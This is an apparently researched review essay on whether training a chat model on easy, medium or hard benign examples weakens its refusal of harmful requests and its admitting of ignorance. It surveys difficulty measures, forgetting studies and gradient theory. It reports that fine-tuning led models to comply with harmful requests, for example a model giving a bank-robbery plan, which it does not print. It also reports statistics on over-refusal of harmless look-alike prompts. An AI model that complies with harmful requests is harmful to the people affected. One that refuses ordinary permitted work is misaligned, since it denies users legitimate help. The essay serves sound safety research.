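# Does training on examples of middling difficulty protect learned safety behaviour?

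## What the question asks and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text one word-piece, or token, at a time. Companies that release such models as chat assistants train them to decline requests for help with serious harm and to admit when they do not know an answer. Either habit can weaken when someone trains the model further on other material, even if that material is harmless. The size of this loss varies considerably between sets of training examples. One possible reason is that the examples differ in difficulty. Some involve tasks the model could already do, some involve tasks it manages now and then, and others involve tasks beyond its ability.

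Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give a small example of a model losing safety behaviour in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), refuses when a user asks how to rob a bank. The researchers trained one copy of it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions with answers, and another on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. Each copy received 200 small updates. Afterwards, the Alpaca copy answered the bank request with a numbered plan, while the GSM8K copy still refused.

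This is a single request, picked for illustration from a comparison of 138 fine-tuned models. The two datasets differ in many ways besides their difficulty for this model, including topic, answer layout and whether answers can be checked as right or wrong. Cao and colleagues did not sort their examples by difficulty. The case shows that the choice of harmless data matters, but it does not show why.

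### How a chat model gains these habits and loses them

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps after that: fine-tuning on written answers, then training on human feedback, and more recently training on tasks whose answers a program can verify.

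The safety habits come from these later stages. To teach refusal, developers include harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. Teaching a model to admit ignorance takes more work, because they must first find out what it does not know. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one procedure. Meta's team took passages from the pre-training data, had the model write a factual question about each, sampled its answers and checked them against the passage. Where the answers were informative but consistently wrong, the team generated a reply that declines to answer. The paper calls this reply a refusal, but "abstention" is clearer, because "refusal" usually means declining a harmful request and a model could lose one habit and keep the other.

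Other people then train the finished model again for their own purposes, most often by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each example consists of a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$, and training makes the target more probable by reducing a quantity called the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the next target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter. Each training step moves the parameters slightly down those slopes, and a setting called the learning rate scales the move.

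In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, with no target answer to copy. A reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. Many versions also subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of an earlier copy.

Both methods change parameters that older abilities also depend on. Researchers call the loss of an earlier ability through new training catastrophic forgetting. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count the questions a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, because a model's average score can stay level when gains offset losses. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting in the common training pipelines they examined. *Forgetting in Language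 Models* (2026) concludes, largely from experiments on small models, that forgetting is avoidable if the model has enough capacity and training keeps its behaviour on the earlier data close to what it was.

"Forgetting" here means the loss of a behaviour, which may not erase what the model learned. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that no longer used some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the dropped rules, but the internal states that encode those rules survived for orders of magnitude more training. Something similar seems to hold for refusal. In the fine-tuned models of Cao and colleagues, a simple classifier could still detect from the internal states that a request was harmful, even when the model answered it.

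Researchers have known since 2023 that training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one pass over ordinary instruction data. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harm from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly, another instruction dataset, did slightly less damage. Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations but did not test them. The models may lose their safety training through catastrophic forgetting, or a dataset full of helpful answers may push them towards helpfulness where it conflicts with harmlessness.

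Those models are long out of date, but newer models show the same effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a Llama 3 model that had complied with none of the harmful test requests complied with 59.6% of them after training on only 100 Alpaca examples. The same training did much less damage to two other learned abilities, answering science questions and recalling news text. Refusal may therefore be unusually fragile, and results about forgetting in general may not apply to it. Fine-tuning can weaken abstention too. *SEAT* (2025) describes models that admitted ignorance about unfamiliar subjects but confidently made up answers after ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated new facts.

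### Three questions about difficulty

The main question is whether a model becomes less honest and less likely to refuse harmful requests when the harmless problems it trains on are easy, medium or hard for it. Difficulty always depends on the model and on how it is measured. A simple measure is the pass rate, the share of the model's sampled answers to a question that are correct. A question is easy if the model always solves it, medium if it sometimes does, and hard if it never does.

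One can also ask whether the difficulty of the old safety examples affects how well a model retains them. A bluntly worded harmful request is presumably easier to learn to refuse than a disguised one, and refusals that were hard to learn may be the first the model loses. An answer would help a developer choose which safety examples to mix into later training, but not which mathematics problems to include.

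A curriculum orders training examples by difficulty, usually from easy to hard. Two runs can use identical examples and differ only in their order. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish curriculum research, which orders the training data, from their own approach, which filters it.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

Much of the case for middling difficulty comes from that paper, which is about models that take images as well as text. Lu and colleagues wanted to explain why these models tend to do better after RL than after SFT on test material unlike the training data. In the form of RL they studied, the model answers each question several times, and training compares each answer's reward with the average for that question. If the answers are all right or all wrong, their rewards don't differ, and the question contributes almost no gradient.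 The model therefore learns mainly from questions of middling difficulty.

To test whether this filtering was the cause, they used eight sampled answers per example to sort the examples by difficulty, then ran plain SFT on equal-sized easy, medium and hard subsets. With the larger of their two models, medium and hard examples raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by nearly the same amount, 7.26 and 7.08 points. Accuracy on artistic renditions of objects rose 1.35 points after training on medium examples but fell 14.07 points after training on hard ones.

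None of these tests involved refusal or honesty. Carrying the idea over means assuming that safety behaviour resembles accuracy on unfamiliar images, in that both lie outside the new training data and the new training can disturb both. With that assumption the hypothesis runs as follows. Take one model and one task, and divide the task's examples into easy, medium and hard by a stated measure. Train a separate copy on each part until all three copies have gained the same amount on fresh questions from the task. The copy trained on medium examples should then show the smallest loss of refusal and of abstention. If $C_D(g)$ is the loss of safety behaviour once training on subset $D$ has produced a gain of $g$, the claim is

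$$C_{\text{medium}}(g) < C_{\text{easy}}(g) \quad\text{and}\quad C_{\text{medium}}(g) < C_{\text{hard}}(g).$$

The condition of equal gain on the new task matters because training settings alone can produce a difference in forgetting as large as any that difficulty might produce. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained the same model on the same tool-use examples with different settings. The run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per update) scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more on a suite of older abilities. In their main experiments, the older abilities include refusing harmful prompts, and the pattern holds for the average across them. An experimenter who trains on easy and hard examples for the same number of steps, and ignores the gain, may only be measuring how much training changed each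 copy of the model.

The condition is hard to meet with easy examples, because a model that already solves every question has little left to gain. In the photograph experiment, the easy subset added 0.96 points, while the medium subset added 7.26. The fairest design would probably train on each subset at several learning rates and compare the curves of loss against gain where they overlap.

One of several competing accounts is that easy data may be safest, because a model that already gives the target answers high probability hardly needs to change. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) gave more weight to examples on which the original model's loss was low. When they trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on mathematics, this method lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.8% compared with ordinary fine-tuning but preserved 5.4%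 more accuracy on the pre-training datasets. They did not test refusal in that comparison.

Alternatively, hard examples may be the only problem, and easy and medium ones may be equally safe. Lu and colleagues' results fit this explanation at least as well as the idea that medium difficulty is best, because their easy subset also did little or no harm, and one version of their method drops only the hard examples.

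The most troublesome possibility is that an apparent effect of difficulty comes from something else about hard questions, which may have longer answers, an unfamiliar layout, or a style far from the model's own. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) kept the questions of Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones generated by Llama-3.2-1B. Training that model on its own answers weakened refusal far less than training it on the original answers. Because the questions were the same, the gap can be explained by how far the original answers were from the model's own way of answering, but not by the difficulty of the questions. A convincing test of the hypothesis would have to vary difficulty within one dataset while keeping the format and source of the answers fixed.

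### How researchers test refusal, over-refusal and abstention

A model that declined every request would look perfectly safe on a test containing only harmful requests. Researchers therefore also test for over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they look harmful, and they test abstention separately.

| Behaviour | Test prompts | Usual measure | Score of a model that declines everything |
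|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful requests | Harmful compliance: share answered | 0%, the best possible |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that look harmful | Share declined | 100%, the worst possible |
| Abstention | Unanswerable questions mixed with answerable ones | Recall: share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision: share of abstentions that were right | Perfect recall, poor precision |

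Measurements of harmful compliance, which some papers call attack success rate, depend on a judge, usually another language model, that labels each answer. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found several problems with these measurements. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Results also depended on the test used. After training on GSM8K, one Llama model looked safer than before on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. They recommend tying every safety comparison to a measured level of skill on the new task, which is similar to the equal-gain condition above.

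Random variation between training runs also makes the question harder to answer. Fraser and colleagues repeated fine-tuning runs, changing only the random seed, and in the most extreme case the share of harmful requests answered ranged from 73% to 82%. A gap of a few points between medium and easy data, from one run of each, would be very weak evidence that difficulty matters.

*XSTest* (2023) introduced a test of over-refusal made up of safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. A typical example, from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. In *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui, Chiang and colleagues built a much larger set of 80,000 such prompts and tested 32 models. The models that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical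 rankings). But models that comply with harmful requests at similar rates can still differ in over-refusal. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), two defended models had comparable harmful compliance, but one declined 66% of a set of harmless look-alikes and the other 99%, compared with 53% for the undefended model.

Abstention tests need answerable questions for the same reason. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used a sample of 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% were unanswerable, so that indiscriminate abstaining would not score well. Kirichenko and colleagues built that benchmark from 20 datasets. They count a reply as abstention if it withholds a direct answer, whether by saying it doesn't know, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what the question leaves out. Their cases include false premises,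 missing details and questions whose answers nobody knows. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it, even though such training improves accuracy on reasoning tasks. A study of difficulty that measured only task accuracy and harmful compliance would miss such a drop in abstention.

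## How the difficulty of a training example is measured

An example may count as hard because a model keeps getting it wrong during training, or because the model gave the example's answer a low probability before training began. These two kinds of measure can identify different examples as hard. Measures of the first kind are older and come from work on classifiers, which are models that choose one label from a fixed list. They require a record of the whole training run. Researchers who train chat models mostly use measures they can take before training.

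### Following an example through training

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, introduced the forgetting event. Let $a_i^t$ be 1 if the model classifies example $i$ correctly at training step $t$, and 0 if it does not. A forgetting event occurs when

$$a_i^{t} > a_i^{t+1},$$

that is, when a right answer turns into a wrong one. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, which a later task causes, this happens while the model is still training on the same data. An example is "unforgettable" if the model learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again. Examples that the model never learns have no forgetting events in the literal sense, so Toneva and colleagues ranked them as if the model had forgotten them infinitely often.

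A related measure is learning speed, which Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, define as the share of epochs after which the model gets the example right. An epoch is one complete pass through the training data, and with $E$ epochs the formula is

$$\text{learning speed}_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} a_i^{e}.$$

For example, a model's record on a hypothetical question with two possible answers might be 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 over six epochs. The model forgets the answer after the second epoch and again after the fifth, so the question has two forgetting events. Its learning speed is 3/6.

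A record of right and wrong answers leaves out how sure the model was. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, therefore used the probability $p_e$ that the model gives to the right answer after each epoch. They call its mean the confidence and its standard deviation the variability:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\mu_i)^2}.$$

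A data map plots every example by its confidence and variability. Examples with high confidence and low variability are "easy-to-learn", those with low confidence and low variability are "hard-to-learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous".

In the table below, item A is the question just described, with invented probabilities. Items B and C are for comparison. The model counts as right when it gives the right answer a probability above 0.5.

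| Item | Probability of the right answer after each epoch | Forgetting events | Learning speed | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.60, 0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0.20 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.48, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.52, 0.48 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

All three items are of exactly middling difficulty when measured by learning speed or by confidence. But "ambiguous" on a data map means that the probability changed a good deal during training, and the probability for B hardly changed. C has the highest variability of the three, although the model learned it steadily and never forgot it. A is grouped with B when forgetting events are counted, but with C on a data map. A result about "ambiguous" examples may therefore not hold for examples of medium difficulty.

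### What the two founding studies found

Toneva and colleagues trained a network five times on each of three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), MNIST with the pixels scrambled in a fixed way, and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of things such as planes and trucks). The share of examples that were never forgotten in any run was 91.7% for MNIST, 75.3% for the scrambled digits and 31.3% for CIFAR-10.

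They then removed examples, starting with the least forgotten, and trained new networks on the rest. Test accuracy held up after they removed 80% of MNIST, 50% of the scrambled digits and 30% of CIFAR-10, whereas removing CIFAR-10 photographs at random lowered it quickly. In general, the more often networks forgot a group of examples, the more accuracy fell when that group was removed. The trend reversed for the most forgotten examples, which suggests that some of them did harm.

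In one experiment, they trained a network alternately on 5,000 photographs with no forgetting events ("unforgettable") and 5,000 with at least one ("forgettable"). The network lost very little accuracy on the unforgettable photographs while it trained on the forgettable ones, but much more on the forgettable photographs while it trained on the unforgettable ones. This may not mean that harder data would protect safety behaviour, because both groups of photographs belonged to the same task. A network that can recognise an odd picture of a truck can presumably recognise a plain one, but there is no obvious similar connection between solving hard mathematics problems and refusing harmful requests.

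Swayamdipta and colleagues worked with language rather than images. They trained RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, to classify text and drew data maps for four datasets. For each dataset, they trained new copies of the model on a third of the examples, chosen by map region, and tested them on material from the same dataset and from other sources. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the datasets. WinoGrande asks which of two nouns fills a gap in a sentence, SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and QNLI is a question-answering task.

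| Training data | WinoGrande: familiar / unfamiliar | SNLI: familiar / unfamiliar | QNLI: familiar / unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7 / 86.0 | 92.0 / 61.8 | 93.7 / 81.7 |
| Random third | 73.3 / 85.6 | 91.3 / 60.4 | 92.7 / 78.3 |
| Highest-confidence third | 69.4 / 83.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9 / 87.2 | 91.8 / 62.0 | 93.3 / 83.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7 / 87.6 | 92.2 / 63.5 | 93.8 / 83.9 |

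Models trained on the ambiguous third did better on unfamiliar tests than models trained on everything. Models trained on the hard-to-learn third did nearly as well, and on WinoGrande the 0.4-point gap is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The results are therefore much stronger evidence of a difference between easy and challenging examples than of one between ambiguous and hard examples. The unfamiliar tests also used the same kind of task with different material, so they did not test abilities that the training data never touches.

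Easy examples were necessary in small training sets. When Swayamdipta and colleagues cut WinoGrande to its most ambiguous 17% or less, the model did no better than guessing, although it still learned something from random subsets of similar sizes. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples made training work again.

### Loss, usable information and pass rate

Researchers still use data maps for classifiers. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, extend the formulas to examples with several labels, a label on every word, or a tree of grammatical relations, mainly by averaging the probabilities of the parts. The method suits chat models less well. It requires training on the full dataset before selecting examples from it, and a run of one or two epochs gives very few measurements to average. A chat model's answer is also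 a long string of tokens, and there may be many other good answers.

Wu (2026), in the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs*, finds no generally accepted definition of difficulty. Work on language models mostly relies on the loss, on perplexity, on the performance of one or more reference models, or on length, including the number of steps in a worked solution. The loss under the starting model is cheap, because it takes a single pass over the target answer. Perplexity is the same information on another scale. For an answer of $T$ tokens and a starting model $\pi_{\theta_0}$, it is

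$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

If the answer to item A is a single token and the model gave it a probability of 0.25 before training, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. Wu warns that perplexity is only a proxy for difficulty, since it also rises when the text comes from an unfamiliar domain. A simple sum whose solution is written in an unusual style could have a higher perplexity than a hard problem solved in the model's own style.

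A low probability can also mean that an answer is rare, whatever the question. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, correct for this by fine-tuning two copies of a model. One copy, $g'$, sees the inputs and the answers. The other, $g$, sees the answers with the inputs left blank, and so learns only how common each answer is. The score of an example, which they call pointwise V-information or PVI, is the difference between the two in bits:

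$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y).$$

A high score means that the model can extract a lot of information about the answer from the input, so the example is easy for it. If the blind copy gives each answer to item A a probability of 0.5, the item's PVI is 0.68 bits after the fifth epoch and −1.32 bits after the sixth. The negative score means that the model would have done better without reading the question. For simplicity, this calculation uses the item's own training probabilities, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues score examples kept out of training.

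Measuring the pass rate requires a way to check answers, but not a target answer. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) take eight samples per programming task and sort the tasks into those the model never, sometimes or always solves. Research on factual knowledge uses a similar scheme with four grades.

Eight samples give only a rough estimate of a problem's difficulty. A model that solves a problem 25% of the time should succeed about twice in eight tries, which makes the problem medium, but there is a 10% chance that all eight tries fail and the problem counts as hard. If the true success rate is 5%, the chance of eight failures is 66%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a model would almost certainly solve such a problem at least once in 256 tries. The "hard" group in an eight-sample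 experiment therefore mixes problems beyond the model's ability with problems it would solve occasionally.

Loss depends on the probability a model gives to one particular target answer, while pass rate counts any answer that the checker accepts. A model may therefore solve a problem every time by its own method and still give the textbook solution a low probability. Sanyal and colleagues defined "easy" by starting loss and Lu and colleagues by sampled answers, so their easy groups may not resemble each other.

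### Label errors among the hard examples

Some examples are hard because their labels are wrong. Toneva and colleagues tested this by changing the labels of a random 20% of CIFAR-10. The most forgotten examples had false labels, and none of the examples with false labels were unforgettable.

Swayamdipta and colleagues ran a similar test with text. They flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande, choosing examples that had been easy to learn, and retrained the model. The altered examples moved towards the low-confidence part of the map. The researchers then built a simple detector that used only confidence and applied it to the original WinoGrande and SNLI datasets. Two of them re-labelled 100 examples from each dataset, half of them flagged by the detector, without knowing which were flagged. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13% of the others.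 In SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. Mislabelled examples get low confidence because the model learns a pattern from thousands of correctly labelled ones, so it keeps predicting the true answer even where the training set marks it as wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues found the same kind of error among the examples with the lowest PVI scores in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One of the hardest was "Cynthia chewed", which the dataset lists as ungrammatical.

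Hard examples can look much better when the labels contain no errors. İnce, Zeraati and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, used computer-generated datasets in which a model translates sentences into formal code. They adapted the data map to long outputs by using inverse perplexity as the measure of confidence. On one dataset, COGS, models trained on the hard-to-learn third reached 53.5% accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts, compared with 42.5% for the full dataset and 3.3% for the ambiguous third. Ambiguous examples are therefore not always better, although part of the difference from Swayamdipta and colleagues' results may be because these models were small and trained from scratch.

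Pass rates have the same weakness, because the check on an answer can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks in which hidden tests decide whether a repair to a program is correct. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, looked for tests that required something the task description never mentioned. Zhang and colleagues counted a task as flawed only if its tests then rejected an actual repair that followed the description. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that a nine-billion-parameter model never solved were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Human labels from a separate project showed a similar difference, 61% against 21%.

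When a task could be fixed by adding a missing requirement to its description, doing so raised the model's score by an average of 2.1 passes out of eight. In one task, a single added sentence raised the score from zero to seven. Tests also often made tasks look easier than they were by accepting wrong repairs. About a quarter of the distinct repairs that passed were wrong, and these occurred at every level of difficulty. In mathematics, *MATH-Beyond* (2025) describes automatic checkers that reject correct solutions because of their formatting, which makes a problem look harder than it is.

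If a model becomes less honest after training on hard examples, the cause could be false answers in many of those examples. An experimenter would have to check the answers in the hard group before attributing the change to difficulty.

### How far the measures agree

Measures that come from the same training process agree fairly well. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained the same image network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared scores including average loss, average accuracy and the number of forgetting events. When the scores were averaged over runs, every pair had a rank correlation above 0.6. A single component accounted for about 85% of the variation, which suggests that the scores largely measure one thing. Kwok and colleagues could not say whether the variability axis of a data map, which defines "ambiguous" examples, also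 measures this.

Scores from single runs are much less dependable. Kwok and colleagues split the dataset into an easier and a harder half using scores averaged over five runs. When they repeated this with a second set of five runs, between 5% and 20% of the examples switched halves. Hard examples varied most. For a large language model, even five runs may be more than a research group can afford.

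Measures based on the text alone are poor predictors of how difficult a model finds an example during training. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) compared features such as sentence length, word rarity and readability with the confidence, variability and loss of three models during training, using 3,647 examples from SNLI. The correlations were close to zero, and all the text features together explained less than a tenth of the variation in any of the training measures. Perplexity did no better, but Toborek and colleagues computed it on the input sentences, so their result does not count against using the perplexity of the answer. Text measures also do not all agree with one another. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) compared fifteen of them and found that the readability formulas gave almost identical rankings, while perplexity was nearly unrelated to most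 of the other measures.

Disagreement among human annotators is a more useful sign of how hard an example is for a model than people's ratings of its difficulty. Toborek and colleagues found that examples on which annotators disagreed about the label tended to be hard for the models too. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated difficulty from which models answer which questions correctly, and on most datasets found little or no correlation with human-based measures of difficulty. Sorting mathematics problems by school grade, for instance, may not sort them by difficulty for a given model.

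### Difficulty for which model, and at what time

Two models can disagree about which examples are hard, even if they are about equally good overall. Kwok and colleagues used difficulty scores on just eight well-chosen photographs to tell two designs of image network apart. With language models, Ethayarajh and colleagues found correlations above 0.80 between different models' PVI scores on SNLI, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, where the models could extract less information from the text and the scores were noisier. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.457 between models on a set of spelling puzzles. The models also differed from people, who found the word "loll" 83% of the time, while the models found it only 2% of the time.

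The choice of model can reverse a conclusion about which examples are useful for training. Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, repeated part of the SNLI experiment with a smaller model related to RoBERTa-large. Training on the ambiguous third again worked well, giving 88.9% accuracy on the test set. Training on the hard-to-learn third gave only 58.6%, compared with the 91.8% Swayamdipta and colleagues obtained. Bishnu and Gondoputro suspected mislabelled examples, but both studies used the same dataset, so the smaller model or differences in training setup probably also contributed to the gap.

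An example's difficulty also depends on what else is in the training data. In *SOI Matters*, Vassef, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2025) sorted examples into six learning patterns, such as always correct, learned late, and forgotten at least twice. Many examples changed pattern when the model learned a second task or language alongside the first.

Finally, training makes examples easier. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), models trained with RL on mathematics eventually solved more problems in one try than the starting model had solved in eight. Many problems that were medium at the start must therefore have become easy, and some hard ones medium. If an experimenter sorts examples only once, before training, the labels gradually go out of date. Sorting them again during training keeps the labels accurate but changes which examples are in the medium group, so the experiment no longer compares fixed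 sets of data.

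## Theory: why difficulty might decide how much a model forgets

In the simplest theory, how much a training example changes the model depends on how likely the model already was to give the right answer. In SFT, the change grows steadily as examples get harder, while in RL it is largest for examples of medium difficulty. On this reasoning alone, medium examples would never be the safest choice. There is a case for them only if we compare how much the model must change to learn a given amount.

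### The size of one training step

Before producing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It converts the logits $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. If the model gives the target token $y$ a probability of $p$, that token adds $-\log p$ to the SFT loss, and the slopes with respect to the logits are

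$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z_v} = \pi_v \quad (v \neq y).$$

Training therefore pushes the target's logit up with a strength of $1-p$, and pushes every other logit down in proportion to that token's probability. The upward push is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9, 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, and 0.95 when $p$ is 0.05. If a larger push always caused more forgetting, the easiest data would cause the least.

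In RL, $p$ stands for the pass rate instead. Suppose that a single logit $\theta$ controls it, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is $p$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p).$$

This is also the variance of the reward. It is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.0475 at 0.05. A problem that the model solves half the time therefore changes it about five times as much as one it solves 5% of the time.

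The exact size depends on the algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of RL, compares rewards within a group of answers to the same problem and divides the differences by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the resulting update is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

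where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for right and wrong answers. In large groups, $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which replaces $\sigma$ with $\sigma^2$. Both versions push hardest in the middle, but the peak is flatter with GRPO.

The chance that all the answers agree, which makes the update zero, is $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

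| Quantity | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT: push on the target's logit, $1-p$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| RL: reward variance, $p(1-p)$ | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| GRPO: large-group update scale, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Chance that eight answers all agree | 43% | 1% | 66% |

Such wasted groups are common. For Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of eight-answer groups would produce no update. Razin, Zhou and colleagues had already proved more generally, in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), that the expected gradient for an input vanishes when its rewards vary little, even if the average reward is far from the best possible.

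The SFT and RL formulas differ by a factor of $1/p$. *GFT* (2026) shows that SFT is equivalent to a form of RL that rewards only an exact copy of the target and weights each success by $1/p$. This weighting turns RL's $p(1-p)$ into SFT's $1-p$. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) proposes dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which removes the factor by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. The push on a target token is then $p(1-p)$, so very improbable tokens no longer dominate.

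The size of the push on the target token is not enough to predict forgetting. If large pushes from improbable tokens were the main cause, DFT should reduce forgetting reliably, and it did not when Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*. They trained three models on mathematics, using ordinary SFT and DFT, and then tested older abilities. The average score on those abilities fell by 4.6, 3.2 and 6.0 points after SFT, and by 3.0, 4.1 and 8.4 points after DFT. With DFT, one model forgot less and the other two forgot more, although all three also learned less mathematics.

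### Direction and the number of steps

A large change to the model is harmless to refusal if it leaves the model's replies to harmful requests alone. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives a formula for how one small training step on an example $(x, y)$ changes the predictions for a different prompt $x'$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y).$$

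Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of pushes on the logits derived above, and $\mathcal{K}$ measures how far the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. For example, training an image network to label a picture of a 4 correctly also raises the probability of "4" for pictures of a 9, because the two look alike. The training example's difficulty enters the formula directly only through $\mathcal{G}$. A hard mathematics problem might barely affect refusal if $\mathcal{K}$ is small, whereas an easy request for a list of instructions might affect it a lot.

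The remaining term, $\mathcal{A}$, depends on the model's current predictions for $x'$. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) explains that predictions tend to change less when the model already puts most of its probability on one option. A near-certain refusal should therefore be more stable than a marginal one. The opening of the reply matters most for safety because later tokens depend heavily on it, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the formula only to the first token.

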